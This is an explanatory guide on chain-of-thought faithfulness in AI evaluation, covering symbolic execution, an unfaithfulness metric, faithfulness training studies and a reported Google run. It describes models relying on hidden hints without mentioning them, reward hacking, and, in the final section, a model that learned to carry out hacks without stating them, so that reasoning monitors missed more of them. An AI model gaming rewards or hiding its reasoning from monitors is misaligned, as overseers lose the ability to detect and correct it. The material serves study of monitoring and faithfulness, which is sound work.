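METR's experiments suggest choosing tasks that the model can't do without writing out its reasoning. The developer can use the early answer to find them, keeping items that the model gets wrong without reasoning and right with it. For a reasoning model, the developer should switch reasoning off for the first attempt if the vendor allows it, since the model may otherwise reason first even when told to print only the answer. Choosing items this way should help with long calculations, but not with a judge's first impressions of a text.

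A more direct way to tie an answer to its steps is to have software carry them out. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) lists this approach, called symbolic execution, among existing ways to improve faithfulness. For the jacket question, the model could write a short program instead of a paragraph of arithmetic, and the software would run it and record the output as the answer key. This prevents the model from calculating €75 and then giving €80 as the answer.

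This guarantees that the recorded answer came from the program. It doesn't guarantee that the program solves the problem, or even that it calculates anything. A simple check is to change the starting price and run it again:

| Program | Result for €80 | Result for €120 | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the price by 1.25, then by 0.75 | €75 | €112.50 | None |
| Multiply the price by (1 + 0.25 − 0.25) | €80 | €120 | Wrong method |
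| Print 80 | €80 | €80 | No calculation |

The second program faithfully shows how the software reached €80, but not why the model wrote that program. The model may have treated the changes as cancelling out, or it may have picked a formula that produces C because the user had suggested that answer. The guarantee also doesn't cover comments or explanations around the code, because the software doesn't run them. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, but not that the formal statement matches the original question or that the model used those steps to reach its answer.

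The same idea can make part of a judge's work transparent. A developer could ask the judge to report the refund amount, whether the clerk knew the approval rule, and whether a supervisor approved the payment. A fixed rule, rather than the judge, would then turn these facts into a score, and the log would show which facts produced an 8. The clerk's clumsy English could still influence what the judge reports, for example by making it overlook an awkwardly worded approval. But any such errors would be in a few specific facts, which a person can check against the transcript much more easily than a general impression.

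### Faithfulness, uncertainty and correctness

Faithful reasoning isn't necessarily more correct. Liu and colleagues examined the relationship with a measure based on how the steps of a chain depend on one another. A highly capable model first maps which earlier steps each step needs. In the jacket solution, "it falls to €75" needs "the price rises to €100". Liu and colleagues then measure how much the tested model's predictions depend on the needed steps (D₂) and how much they depend on other earlier text as well (D₁):

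unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

If D₁ is 0.2 and D₂ is 0.8, a fifth of the dependence is on text that the reasoning doesn't present as relevant. Liu and colleagues calculate this for the whole chain and separately for the final answer.

To test the measure, Qwen3-30B was given its own earlier answer, told that an expert considered it correct, and instructed not to mention this information. Unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, from 2.9% to 6.2% on the harder Omni-MATH-2, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which requires combining several facts. The score for the whole chain did not rise. When the model was instead given an outline of the intermediate steps, the whole-chain score rose on all three datasets. The measure therefore seems to locate hidden influences roughly where they occur. But these are small changes in averages, so they don't show that it can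 identify individual unfaithful responses.

Answers with higher unfaithfulness tended to be more uncertain, with rank correlations from 0.330 to 0.796 across the models and datasets. The way unfaithfulness is measured may account for some of this correlation. If the supporting steps already make €75 almost certain, other text can't change the prediction much, so D₁ will usually be small. Uncertainty here is the spread of the model's token probabilities after it has written one chain, not the agreement rate across several chains, so the correlation doesn't mean that unanimous votes come with faithful rationales.

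Unfaithfulness scores had no consistent relationship with correctness. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer from Qwen3-30B, the wrong answer has the higher score about 44% of the time on each of the two mathematics datasets and 63% of the time on 2WikiMultiHopQA. A developer who used this score to look for wrong answer keys would therefore do slightly worse than chance in mathematics. This makes sense because written reasoning can accurately reflect how a model reached a wrong answer. Detecting unfaithfulness may also be hardest when models are wrong, which is when it matters most. According to its subtitle, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) finds that detection based on such metrics fails in those cases.

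### Training for faithfulness

Training that rewards only correct answers does not directly encourage faithful explanations. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) illustrates this with a training task in which each arithmetic problem comes with a note that a Stanford professor guessed a certain number. The guess is right 75% of the time. The model gets one point for each correct answer, so always copying the guess earns 0.75 points per problem on average. Copying therefore raises the score of any model that solves fewer than three-quarters of the problems itself. The model gets the same reward whether or not it mentions the professor.

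Ordinary training can make written reasoning slightly less faithful, even without hints. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on its own correct responses. On MATH, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 78.2%, but unfaithfulness over the whole chain also rose, from 17.3% to 19.8%. They then changed the training objective to reward steps that the model could predict from their supporting steps alone, which lowered unfaithfulness only to 19.7%. A version that also deleted steps irrelevant to the answer reached 18.3%, still above the original model. On Omni-MATH-2, however, that version was less unfaithful than the original model, at 20.9% against 22.1%. None of these changes reduced accuracy, but Liu and colleagues call the gains from the faithfulness objective relatively modest.

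A developer can instead train a model directly on a test of faithfulness, though the model may then learn to do well only on that test. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues had three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, write several chains for each question and scored the chains with one test. They then trained each model either to imitate the most faithful chain or to prefer it to the least faithful one, and measured the effect on other faithfulness tests.

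Gains on one text-based test often failed to carry over to another. When the researchers trained on one of four such tests, scores on the other tests improved in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If training had no effect on the other tests, about 36 of 72 would improve by chance. Training on the unlearning test, which removes the knowledge behind a step from the model's parameters, improved the text-based scores more reliably, in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. The logic figure leaves out one of the six combinations of model and training method.

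The improvements could also be small. On the science questions, training on the filler-text test raised the unlearning score by 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was about 83% of the gain from training directly on the unlearning test, which was itself only about 0.05.

Sun, Wang and colleagues read the new chains and found that gains shared by several text-based tests usually came from reasoning that fitted the final answer better. Such reasoning is useful in a rationale, but it supports the answer more than it reveals the answer's cause. Gains on the unlearning test came from stating the relevant facts more explicitly. A developer who reports an improvement on one test should therefore name the test and include results from at least one test not used in training.

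Another approach rewards reasoning that helps predict the model's behaviour. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes Hase and Potts's Counterfactual Simulation Training, which rewards a chain of thought if another model can use it to predict how the original model would respond to a changed prompt. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, similarly suggests changing whatever factor the model called decisive in its reasoning and checking that its behaviour changes accordingly.

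For a judge, the reward could come from the earlier test, in which someone deletes the approval rule and the judge scores the refund transcript again. A judge can't easily earn this reward by mentioning every possible influence, because a false mention leads to a wrong prediction. The method still covers only the changes the trainer thinks to make.

### An accidental penalty at Google

Training can also make reasoning less faithful by discouraging a model from mentioning what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacks accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn the training reward without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures.

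During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might have concluded that hacking was becoming less common.

These percentages have different bases, so it helps to convert them to rough counts. If there were 100 hacks at the start and the number rose by 26%, in line with the solution features, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. On these assumptions, most hacks were still visible in the reasoning at the end, but a monitor that relied on the text would have missed about four times as many as before. The much larger fall in hacking-related terms could mean that the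 model mentioned each hack more briefly or in different words.

In a comparable Google run, where the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever assigned the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the decline in the other run, although this comparison involves only two runs. The size of the effect may differ for other models, since Cheng notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their chain of thought.

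Developers of evaluation content could create the same pressure unintentionally. Suppose a generator sees the answer key before it writes the rationale, and some rationales include a statement that it worked backwards from the key. A developer might delete these rationales because they look unprofessional, then train the next generator on the rest. The new generator would learn to leave out the statement but could still work backwards. It would be safer to use such statements to decide which items need checking, keep the original reasoning in the log, and train only on whether the finished items are sound.
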